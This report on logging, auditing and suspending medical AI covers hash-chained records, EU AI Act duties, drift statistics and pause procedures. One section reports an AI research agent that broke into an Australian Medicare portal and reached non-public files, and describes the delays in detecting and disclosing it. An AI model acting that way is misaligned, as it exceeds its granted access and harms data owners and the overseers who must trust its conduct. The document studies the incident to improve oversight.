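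*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even a complete list of inputs, outputs and tool calls leaves out too much, because many serious failures happen when people and software misunderstand who is supposed to do what. The paper proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each point where a person was meant to check, each attempt to correct a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision. In the follow-up example, the doctor may think that the agent tells the patient about the appointment, while the agent's instructions leave that to the doctor. The patient could then miss the scan even if every tool call succeeded.

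An agent's summary can't replace these entries, because it may leave out a step that failed. If the booking system rejects the CT request and the agent writes "follow-up arranged", only the booking system's reply shows what happened. The logging software should therefore capture that reply directly from the booking system.

### Protecting the record from changes

A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. The usual protection is append-only storage, where users can add entries but can't change or delete them, combined with access rights that limit who may read or manage the log. Ideally, the people who manage the log are not the people whose work it records.

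The computers involved also need synchronised clocks. If the radiologist's workstation runs two minutes slow, the log may show that she opened the scan before the tool had finished analysing it. She would then seem to have formed an independent opinion even though she had seen the tool's answer.

Someone with enough access can still get around append-only storage, so many systems add a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

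A toy version can be checked by hand. Each letter has a value, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on, and the values in an entry are added to give its letter total. The entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of (3 × the previous fingerprint) + the letter total. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0. In this example, unlike the man's case, the tool reports a shadow and the radiologist rejects it.

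| Entry | Text | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 1 becomes NORMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's finding | SHADOW | 70 | 3 × 0 + 70 = 70 | 70 | 73 |
| 2. The radiologist's action | OPENED | 59 | 3 × 70 + 59 = 269 | 69 | 78 |
| 3. Her final report | NORMAL | 73 | 3 × 69 + 73 = 280 | 80 | 07 |

Suppose the patient sues, and someone at the hospital changes the first entry to NORMAL so that the tool appears to have missed the shadow. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 70. If they change the fingerprint to 73, the second entry stops matching, and so on down the chain. They can hide the change only by recalculating every fingerprint, which changes the final one from 80 to 07.

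But someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The chain reveals the change only if a copy of the final fingerprint is kept somewhere that person can't reach. The hospital could send that fingerprint to the developer or a regulator every night, without sending any patient data.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, designed so that nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. The toy has only 100 fingerprints and gives SHADOW and an anagram of it the same one. Even a perfect chain shows only that nobody altered an entry after the event. If a radiologist works under a colleague's login, the chain preserves the wrong name.

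### What the law requires

European law specifies little about what a medical AI log must contain. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the developer and the deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodily features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

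Article 12 doesn't specify any fields that the X-ray tool must log, and it doesn't mention tampering. A developer could argue that a time, an image reference and an output are enough, which would leave the hospital with no record of how long the radiologist looked at the scan.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require developers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The man's tumour came to light after eight months, when logs kept for only the minimum could already have been deleted. Both articles also require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose. A tool that looks for slow-growing cancers presumably needs years, but the Act doesn't give a figure. The software company Flux Point Studios points out that developers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. Under the revised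 Product Liability Directive, a patient can sue up to ten years after the product's sale, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have lost the evidence.

Developers also have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* quotes the text, and the same limit applies to deployers. If the X-ray tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the confidence figures while the hospital's reporting system holds the signatures. The developer and the hospital can both obey the law and still be unable to match the figures to the signatures, unless they agreed on a shared case number.

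Even these duties, due to start in August 2028 for medical devices, may never apply to the X-ray tool. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming device law to move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission specifically reimposed them. When members of the European Parliament considered the same move during the Omnibus negotiations, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The Omnibus did not move devices, and Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the device reform to decide whether they move. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the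 committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals and insurers to have audit controls, which are ways to "record and examine" activity in any system that contains electronic health information. A companion provision requires them to review those records regularly, which goes further than Article 12's focus on the ability to record. But HIPAA's rule is meant to protect privacy, so a typical log shows who opened the man's file but not which version of the tool read his scan. Drug manufacturers face much more detailed rules, including the FDA's 21 CFR Part 11.

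### Standards that could fill the gap

Technical standards may eventually supply what the AI Act leaves out. Under the draft ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and an indication of severity. The draft lists three kinds of trigger for an entry: ordinary operation, such as an error or a user's request; automated monitoring, such as a drift warning; and human oversight, such as an override. Developers would also be expected to justify their choice of events, state how accurate their timestamps are, and specify what happens when the log's memory is full.

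VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, says that a European draft standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to show companies how to satisfy Article 12 and refers to this international draft for technical help. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European standard. Neither standard is specific to medicine, so the hospital would still have to decide for itself to log the make of X-ray machine.

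Health data formats come closer to what the hospital needs. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging medical records, has a record type called AuditEvent for who did what and when, and another called Provenance for how data came about. Either can name software as the actor. In 2025, HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, put to a ballot a draft guide to labelling and documenting AI's contribution, *AI Transparency on FHIR*. Such formats would let two hospitals compare their records of the same tool, but a correctly formatted Provenance record can still leave out the confidence figure.

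### When records have exposed a fault

Records of AI use have revealed serious faults, mostly when someone compared them with patients' later outcomes. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with the eventual diagnoses in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At an alert threshold within the developer's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. This pattern appears only across thousands of cases with known outcomes, because a low score for one septic patient looks like bad luck.

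Records also exposed human faults. In the study of blood clots in the lungs, hospital records showed how unevenly radiologists accepted the AI's findings. At Cigna, the figure of 1.2 seconds per denial came from the company's own documents. Cigna could have used the same numbers to check whether its doctors were reading the files, but it was journalists who made them public.

Logs can also give a warning before any outcomes are known. When the X-ray tool went from missing a quarter of small shadows to missing half, the number it flagged would have fallen from about 1.5 a day to 1. Over 20 working days, the total would fall from 30 to 20, a drop that chance alone would produce about one time in 30. Over 60 days, it would fall from 90 to 60, which chance would produce less than one time in 1,000. A computer can do this count every night without taking up any of the radiologist's time. Re-reading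 20 scans a day would not have revealed the change within a month.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make a change harder to detect. The hospital might also have had fewer patients with shadows, so someone would need to look at the scans before concluding that the tool was at fault. In those 60 days, about 30 more patients than before would have gone home with a missed shadow. Still, this is probably the hospital's cheapest check, provided that the log records small shadows separately from other findings and someone thinks to look.

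### Whether anyone reads them

Researchers don't seem to have measured how often hospitals read their AI logs. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary access logs. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million to settle a HIPAA case. Someone had used a former employee's login every day for a year to open the records of about 80,000 people. The group's computers could record this activity, but the US health department found that the group had failed to review its access logs regularly, even though it had identified that risk itself.

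Some AI logs would be of little use even to a careful reader. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, describe five common defects: missing events, missing fields, deletion in under six months, logging that is manual or covers only a sample, and no link between an entry and the software version. They tested their method on compliance questionnaires about nine AI systems and found that seven had shortcomings in more than one area, such as logging and human oversight. The sample is very small, and the researchers judged what organisations had written about their systems without inspecting the logs. They also treat an operator's identity as a mandatory field, which Article 12 doesn't require for most systems.

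People usually take aviation as the model. An earlier proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, called for an equivalent of the flight recorder in highly automated systems, and wanted medical devices to record every keypress alongside sensor data. But they insist that accidents still need investigators, who combine the data with witnesses' accounts and physical evidence to work out what happened and how to prevent it next time. An airline crash is also obvious, and an agency exists to examine the recorder, whereas nobody has a reason to check the record after a missed shadow in a patient who feels fairly well.

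So the hospital has to give the job to named people. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a senior radiologist audits recorded diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. At the X-ray hospital, the safety officer might review the nightly counts once a week, while the senior radiologist looks at every case in which a later CT scan contradicted a "normal" report. Neither task is large, but both compete for time with work that feels more urgent.

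### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia showed that reading a log is not enough either. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The agent had found a way to make the portal's server run its instructions without a password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) assembles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account.

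| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past training and testing activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
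| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI evidently had records good enough to reveal the breach, but it didn't look at them for about eight weeks, until a separate incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face prompted a review. It then waited almost four weeks to tell the Australians. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first, and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If Services Australia's own systems recorded the intrusion, nobody there noticed in 84 days.

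The government was also slow. The agency asked OpenAI for details eleven days after staff read the email, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors have also criticised how Services Australia handles notifications of its own data breaches.

The harm seems to have been limited. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. This finding is reliable only if the log behind it was complete, because the agent could have reached those records through file requests that the log omitted.

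Better logging would have done little to shorten these delays. Continuous monitoring might have removed most of the first eight weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such monitoring for AI agents, alongside comprehensive logs, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Shortening the next four weeks would have required a duty to report. EU device law requires developers of products like the X-ray tool to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if a patient has died. That law wouldn't have covered a research agent that strayed onto a government website.

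A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. HIPAA deals with this by treating a breach of health data as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't gain time by leaving its logs unread.

### Privacy and the surveillance of staff

A log that recorded everything would hold a second copy of every patient's scan, which could also be stolen. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need and sometimes to erase it, which is hard to reconcile with a record designed never to change.

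Keeping sensitive material outside the log solves part of the problem. Fatouros and colleagues' design stores references to sensitive evidence, where feasible, instead of copies. The X-ray log could contain a link to the image in the hospital's archive, along with the image's fingerprint to prove that nobody has since altered it. If the hospital later has to erase the image, the chain of entries remains intact, but investigators can no longer check the image the tool analysed. The hospital therefore still has to decide how long a possible claim or investigation justifies keeping the scan.

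The objection from staff is harder to meet, because the fields that worry them are among the most useful. The time a radiologist spends on each scan can reveal whether she is signing reports without reading the scans. A manager can also use it to press the slowest reader to hurry, which would make her review worse. The figure is also unreliable, because she may have spent four minutes on a scan when the phone rang, or ten seconds on one that was obviously normal. Logging overrides may also push her towards agreeing with the tool.

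German works councils have a legal right to be involved when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a hospital there would have to negotiate over such a log. It could offer to show managers only department-wide figures, and to let a safety team see names when investigating a particular case. Falco and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in aviation, where airlines voluntarily disclose individual incident reports and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data. They would prefer compulsory publication in anonymous form. That could work for a tool used in hundreds of hospitals, but in a department with three radiologists, everyone would know whose records they were reading.

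## When a deployed system should be paused, and what happens to patients meanwhile

Reading the log protects patients only if somebody can act on what it shows. If the safety officer at the X-ray hospital notices on a Friday evening that the tool has been flagging far fewer small shadows than usual, she may not know whether the drop is big enough to matter, whether she has the authority to switch the tool off, or who would read Saturday's 200 scans if she did.

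A hospital can settle these questions before it starts using the tool. The table lists the five parts of a suspension, with figures worked out below.

| Part | What the hospital decides | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which result leads to a suspension | 27 wrong reports among 383 checked scans |
| Authority | Who can order it, including at night | The safety officer on duty, with a committee reviewing the order next day |
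| Technical means | How staff stop the tool | Switch it off, restrict it to some scans, or return to an earlier version |
| Fallback | Who does the work meanwhile | Radiologists, taking the most urgent scans first |
| Restart test | What the tool must achieve before it returns | At most 25 wrong reports among 441 scans that it reads silently |

Bailo and colleagues list uncertainty about who has the authority to pause, roll back or retire a system among the common governance failures in medical AI. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that some American hospital groups, including Parkview Health, now address this before launching an AI tool by designing a way to stop it.

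Being able to pause a system is of limited use if patients have no alternative. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after it gave users advice on losing weight. The charity had already decided to close its helpline, which was staffed by people, so people seeking help lost both services within days.

The technical response also has to fit the fault. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the errors, but it would not have corrected the drift in March, which came from the new X-ray machine.

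### How many scans it takes to notice

If the tool sends one patient's report to another patient, the hospital should stop it at once, without waiting for statistics. A rise in the error rate is harder to recognise. Even if the tool is still wrong on only 5% of scans, a radiologist who checks 20 scans has about a one in four chance of finding two or more errors.

Suppose the hospital wants to know if the rate has risen from 5% to 8%, which would mean 16 wrong reports a day instead of 10. The number of scans it has to check is approximately

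*n* = [*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the normal error rate, 0.05, and *p*₁ is the rate the hospital wants to detect, 0.08. The square roots measure how much chance makes the results vary. The hospital chooses *z*₁ and *z*₂ according to how often it is willing to be wrong. Setting *z*₁ at 1.645 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and setting *z*₂ at 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 8%. With these values,

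*n* = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 383

Among 383 scans, the hospital would expect about 19 wrong reports at the normal rate and 31 at the higher one. It would raise the alarm at 27. How long the check takes depends on how many scans a radiologist checks each day.

| Scans checked a day | Days needed | Extra wrong reports in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 230 |
| 20 | 19 | 115 |
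| 200 | 2 | 12 |

Checking every scan is by far the fastest option, but it would return the hospital to case-by-case review. The hospital could instead check 20 scans a day and, whenever something looks odd, check all 200 each day for two days. That would give it a fairly reliable answer from about 400 readings.

Small changes take far longer to find. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, the hospital would have to check about 3,100 scans, which would take more than two weeks even if radiologists checked every scan. An 80% chance of detection also means that the first test would miss one in five real rises to 8%.

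### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

The calculation assumes that the hospital tests once. In practice it would keep testing, and each test is another chance for bad luck to look like a fault. A hospital that checked all 200 scans and tested a new batch every two days would run about 180 tests a year. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it could expect about nine false alarms even if the tool had not changed.

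Clinical researchers have the same problem, because they want to stop a trial early if a treatment is doing harm. If they test the accumulating results five times at the usual 5% standard, the overall risk of a false alarm is about 14%. A stopping rule keeps that risk at 5% by requiring stronger evidence than usual at each look. Pocock's rule uses a standard of about 1.6% at all five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule first requires a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, then relaxes to about 4% by the last look. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and a committee independent of the researchers usually reviews the interim results. A hospital could adopt both practices.

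But a trial ends, and the X-ray tool may run for years, so the methods factories use to monitor production suit it better. The simplest is a control chart, which plots the errors found each week against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. If a radiologist checks 100 scans a week and expects 5 errors, the chart signals at 12. False alarms would occur about once every four and a half years. But if the error rate rose to 8%, the count would have only a one in ten chance of reaching the limit each week, so the hospital would take ten weeks on average to detect the rise.

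A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up evidence from week to week. For the X-ray tool, the hospital could add 15 points for each wrong report and subtract 1 for each right one, never letting the score fall below zero. At the normal error rate, 100 scans would add 75 points and subtract 95, so the score would stay near zero. At 8%, they would add 120 and subtract 92, so it would climb. With an alarm at 150 points and 20 checks each working day, the hospital would get a false alarm about once in three years. It would detect a rise to 8% in about 23 working days on average, less than half the time the weekly chart needs with the same amount of checking.

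### Powers to stop a system in Europe

The EU AI Act divides the power to stop a system between developers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to supply a stop button or something similar that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the developer must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

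Article 26(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets out the hospital's own duty. If the hospital has reason to consider that using the X-ray tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. It doesn't have to prove that the tool has harmed anyone. Every diagnostic tool makes some errors, so "risk" here means more than the risk people reasonably accept from such a product.

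The article doesn't set a numerical threshold for suspending a system or require a fallback. A hospital could comply by switching the tool off and leaving 200 scans unread. The article also refers only to suspending "the use of that system", so it is unclear whether suspending the tool on one machine would be enough.

These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and some tools may be exempt for longer. According to the law firm Cooley, if a model was lawfully on the market before the deadline, its developer can keep selling it without meeting these duties unless the developer changes the design significantly. The European medical device rules already apply. They require manufacturers to correct or withdraw unsafe products, and they let national authorities step in if manufacturers don't.

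### Recalls in the United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of the hospital's duty to suspend. The FDA can order a recall, but companies start nearly all recalls themselves. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must normally tell the FDA within ten working days. A recall doesn't always take the product out of use, because the term also covers corrections, including software updates. If the developer of the X-ray tool recalled version 4.2, the hospital might install version 4.3 and keep using the tool.

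The FDA listed 1,247 AI-enabled devices in August 2025 (Healthcare Brew, 2025), up from fewer than 700 in 2023. Two studies have counted recalls of these devices.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| When recalls came | 43% within a year of clearance | Half within 458 days of authorisation |

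Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls of 60 devices, some of which were recalled more than once. Companies attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. The share of recalls in the first year was about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, which suggests that testing before sale misses faults that soon appear in use. In November 2024, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

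The other study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. This fits the idea that weakly tested devices fail more often, but the numbers are small (13 and 17 recalled devices) and the two groups may differ in other ways. After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues could not show a clear difference.

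They also found that 2.1% of software-only products had been recalled, compared with 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment. Pure software may be safer because it has no parts to break. But companies can also fix it with an ordinary update that they don't label a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves such updates out. Recall figures also exclude a hospital's own decision to switch a tool off, so they probably understate how often AI tools go wrong.

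### What happened when organisations paused AI

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts after the pandemic changed the hospital's patients. The model had learned from patients whose fevers were often a sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers caused by a virus. A committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI had the authority to stop the model and did so less than four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived.

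Complaints from nurses prompted the pause. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked whether alerts had increased, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). The 24 hospitals had 35% fewer patients in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case than in the three weeks before it, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

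Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The case for the pause depends only partly on the alerts' accuracy, because nurses who get too many alerts have less time to respond to each. Switching the model off probably did patients little harm, because even before the pandemic it had missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis.

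The nurses' complaints also came sooner than an error rate could have, because the hospital would have needed final diagnoses to calculate one. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report doubts about an AI system, and telling them what came of the report. This works better for false alarms than for missed findings. A nurse notices an alert that makes no sense, but nobody at the X-ray hospital would have noticed that the tool had not flagged the shadow on the scan of the man with the cough.

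In June 2025, NHS England paused a project in which researchers had trained a model called Foresight on de-identified health records from about 57 million people, to predict what might happen to patients next. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for the pause. Its members hadn't known that the project was using family doctors' data that the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research. NHS England agreed to stop while its data protection officer reviewed the matter.

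The objection concerned permission to use the data, and nobody had claimed that the model made errors. The pause did not disrupt anyone's care, because the model was still in development. But the project seems to have lacked a clear test for when to restart. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the data protection regulator that the officer's first review had addressed too narrow a question. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, last edited in July 2025, about six weeks after the pause began, describes the project as "currently paused" but gives no date or condition for restarting it. If Foresight would have helped patients, a long pause would deprive them of that benefit, and no one could identify them.

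A hospital can also lose a system without choosing to, because many health tools run on general-purpose models that their developers can withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Businesses that had built software on OpenAI's models kept their access, but a clinic whose staff used ChatGPT directly would have had to evaluate a new model while already relying on it. A contract can require notice and a period when both versions run, so the hospital can compare them. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers avoids the problem because the developer can't switch off its copy.

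### When stopping does harm

The worst recent sudden stops have come from cyberattacks, which give hospitals no time to prepare. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals in south-east London. The two hospital groups worst affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. One of them, King's College Hospital, later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The failure had nothing to do with AI, and a planned suspension should go much better, but patients would face similar delays if a hospital switched off an AI tool it could no longer work without.

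Suppose the X-ray hospital has come to rely on the tool's reports and has one radiologist to take over. If she needs four minutes for each scan, she can read 120 in an eight-hour day, leaving 80 unread. After five days 400 scans are waiting, and a patient who joins the queue then will wait more than three days for a report. The man with the cough would be better off, because she might find the shadow that the tool missed, and three days is a short delay compared with eight months. But a patient with a collapsed lung could die during the wait, so someone has to sort the scans by reason for referral instead of leaving her to read them in the order they arrive.

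Four minutes may also be optimistic if she is out of practice after years of working with the tool. Hospitals already rehearse for electronic record failures and could rehearse for a pause in the same way.

Stopping a system is most dangerous when it controls treatment directly. Some insulin pumps use software to adjust the dose every few minutes. A person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin from the pump, so the pump must keep delivering it when the software is paused, usually at a fixed rate that a clinician has set beforehand. In 2024 Tandem, which makes such pumps, recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting. This drained the pump's battery and could shut it down early, and the company had received reports of 224 injuries. Users kept their pumps and installed a corrected version of the app.

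The smart speaker that adjusted insulin for people with type 2 diabetes would be easier to stop. It changed the dose only about once a week, so most patients could probably stay on their last dose for a few days, provided they knew whom to call if their blood sugar fell too low.

### Stopping only part of the system

A hospital can often avoid much of this harm by suspending the system only where it fails. Suppose the whole rise in errors from 5% to 8% comes from a new X-ray machine that takes 50 of the day's 200 scans. The tool is then wrong on 17% of the new machine's scans and still on 5% of the rest. For the table, we assume that the radiologist, working without the tool, is wrong on 6% of scans and can read 120 a day.

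| | Scans for the radiologist | Wrong reports from each day's scans | Scans left unread each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool running | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Suspend it everywhere | 200 | 12, once she has read them all | 80 |
| Suspend it for the new machine | 50 | 10.5 | 0 |

The partial suspension gives patients the fewest wrong reports and no delays, because on the old machines the tool is still slightly better than the radiologist.

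Checking each machine separately also reveals the fault much sooner. The hospital could detect an increase in wrong reports from 5% to 17% by checking 40 of the new machine's scans, less than a day's supply, and raising the alarm at five wrong reports. If it sampled randomly from all the machines' scans, it would need 383, because the other machines' normal results would make the overall increase smaller.

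Better still, the hospital can treat the purchase of a new machine as a trigger for a pause. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to identify new equipment in advance and check a model's outputs when it arrives. They cite a hip-fracture model that turned out to rely on which scanner took the image. In March the hospital could have had a radiologist read every scan from the new machine until the tool passed a test on its scans, so that no patient depended on the tool's reports in the meantime.

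When Utah's medical board demanded that the state suspend the prescription chatbot, officials kept the programme running and took one drug off its list. That is reasonable if the danger is confined to a few drugs, but it doesn't address the board's broader worry about patients staying too long on medicines that no longer suit them. Partial suspension depends on knowing where the fault lies. If the X-ray tool's errors rose on every machine and nobody knew why, the hospital couldn't identify any part that was safe to keep running.

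A hospital can pause an AI agent in part by removing some of its permissions. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals should limit an agent's access according to what it could break. He suggests asking whether an action is reversible, whether it changes a live system, and how far its effects spread before a person sees them. Hughes, who works on AI products, offers this as opinion, without test results, but his approach suggests an order for removing permissions. The hospital could first remove the follow-up scan agent's power to cancel appointments, then its power to book them, and leave it able to look up old images.

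Stopping an agent mid-task can cause errors. If it has cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. The agent should therefore finish or undo its current step before it stops, and staff need a list of unfinished tasks to take over.

### Setting the threshold and restarting

The figures in the table can also help set the threshold. It should be based on the fallback's error rate rather than the X-ray tool's usual 5%, because patients get the fallback when the tool is off. If the radiologist is wrong on 6% of scans, switching the tool off at its usual error rate would add two wrong reports a day. If the tool's error rate rose to 8%, switching it off would prevent four wrong reports a day but add 80 scans to the daily queue. A full suspension would then be worthwhile only if a wrong report does more than 20 times as much harm as a delayed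 one. That is plausible for a missed tumour, but less so for a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary CT scan. If the radiologist were wrong on 10% of scans, a full suspension would make patients worse off even with the tool at 8%.

So a hospital needs to know the error rate and speed of the fallback as well as the tool. It can get the fallback's error rate from the 20 scans a day that the radiologist reads without the tool to keep up her skills. After 72 days she would have read 1,440, enough to estimate a 6% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. To measure her speed, the hospital could occasionally switch the tool off for a day, with a second radiologist ready to clear the queue. Researchers don't seem to have measured how the harm to patients from such delays compares with the harm from leaving a faulty tool running. Hospitals could begin to find out by switching the tool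 off on randomly chosen days and comparing patients scanned then with patients scanned on other days.

Because these downsides are uncertain, a hospital could use two thresholds. After a modest rise in errors, staff would check every scan for two days, and the hospital would suspend the system only if those checks confirmed the rise. For a fault that could kill someone within hours, it would make sense to suspend the system first and investigate afterwards.

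Before the suspension, the hospital looked for evidence that the tool had got worse, but to restart it, the hospital needs evidence that it is good enough. A lack of new complaints doesn't count, since nobody is using the tool. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model silently before relying on it in a new setting. The X-ray hospital could do this throughout the suspension, comparing the tool's hidden reports with the radiologist's and asking a second radiologist to settle disagreements.

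The hospital could let the tool return if it makes at most 25 wrong reports in 441 scans. A tool that is still wrong on 8% of scans would have less than a 5% chance of passing, while one whose error rate is back to 5% would pass nearly 80% of the time. The test would take about four days, since the radiologist already reads 120 scans a day. But only four or five of 441 ordinary scans would show a small shadow. To find out whether the tool can now detect the kind of shadow it missed in the man with the cough, the hospital would also have to test it on a few hundred stored scans that show such shadows, including some from the new machine.

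## Audit, stopping and sign-off in laboratories and drug manufacturing

Drug factories and research laboratories can usually suspend an AI system without keeping patients waiting for a report, as a hospital might, because factories usually have stock in a warehouse and most research can wait a week. The rules for the two settings differ greatly, however. A factory must keep protected records and have people approve its medicines, whatever technology it uses, while a university laboratory that uses AI to design a toxic compound may have no duties under AI law.

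### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems built solely for research, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts most work on an AI system before it goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom, and they could expect other rules to apply once research led to a product.

The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on how dangerous the work is. If a university builds the enzyme agent for its own chemists, the agent is exempt whether it handles a harmless protein or a poison. Laws on chemical safety, infectious organisms and animal experiments still apply, but they don't generally require a record of what the agent did or a way to stop it.

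The rules get stricter as a compound gets closer to patients. If the agent finds a promising drug, the animal safety studies that regulators rely on must follow good laboratory practice, trials in people must follow good clinical practice, and production must follow GMP. Each stage tests the drug again, so an early mistake by the agent will more often waste money than injure a patient. This is a fair defence of the exemption, but it doesn't cover accidents inside the laboratory or published findings that doctors act on before any regulator has checked them.

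### Electronic records and signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, is meant to make electronic records and signatures as trustworthy as paper ones. It applies when a company uses electronic files to keep records that other FDA rules require, such as the record of how a factory made a batch of tablets.

Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. If an operator types a mixing temperature of 62°C and later corrects it to 52°C, an inspector must be able to see both figures and when each was entered. The company must keep the trail for as long as the record, which for batch records is normally at least a year after the batch expires. For tablets with a three-year shelf life, that means about four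 years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

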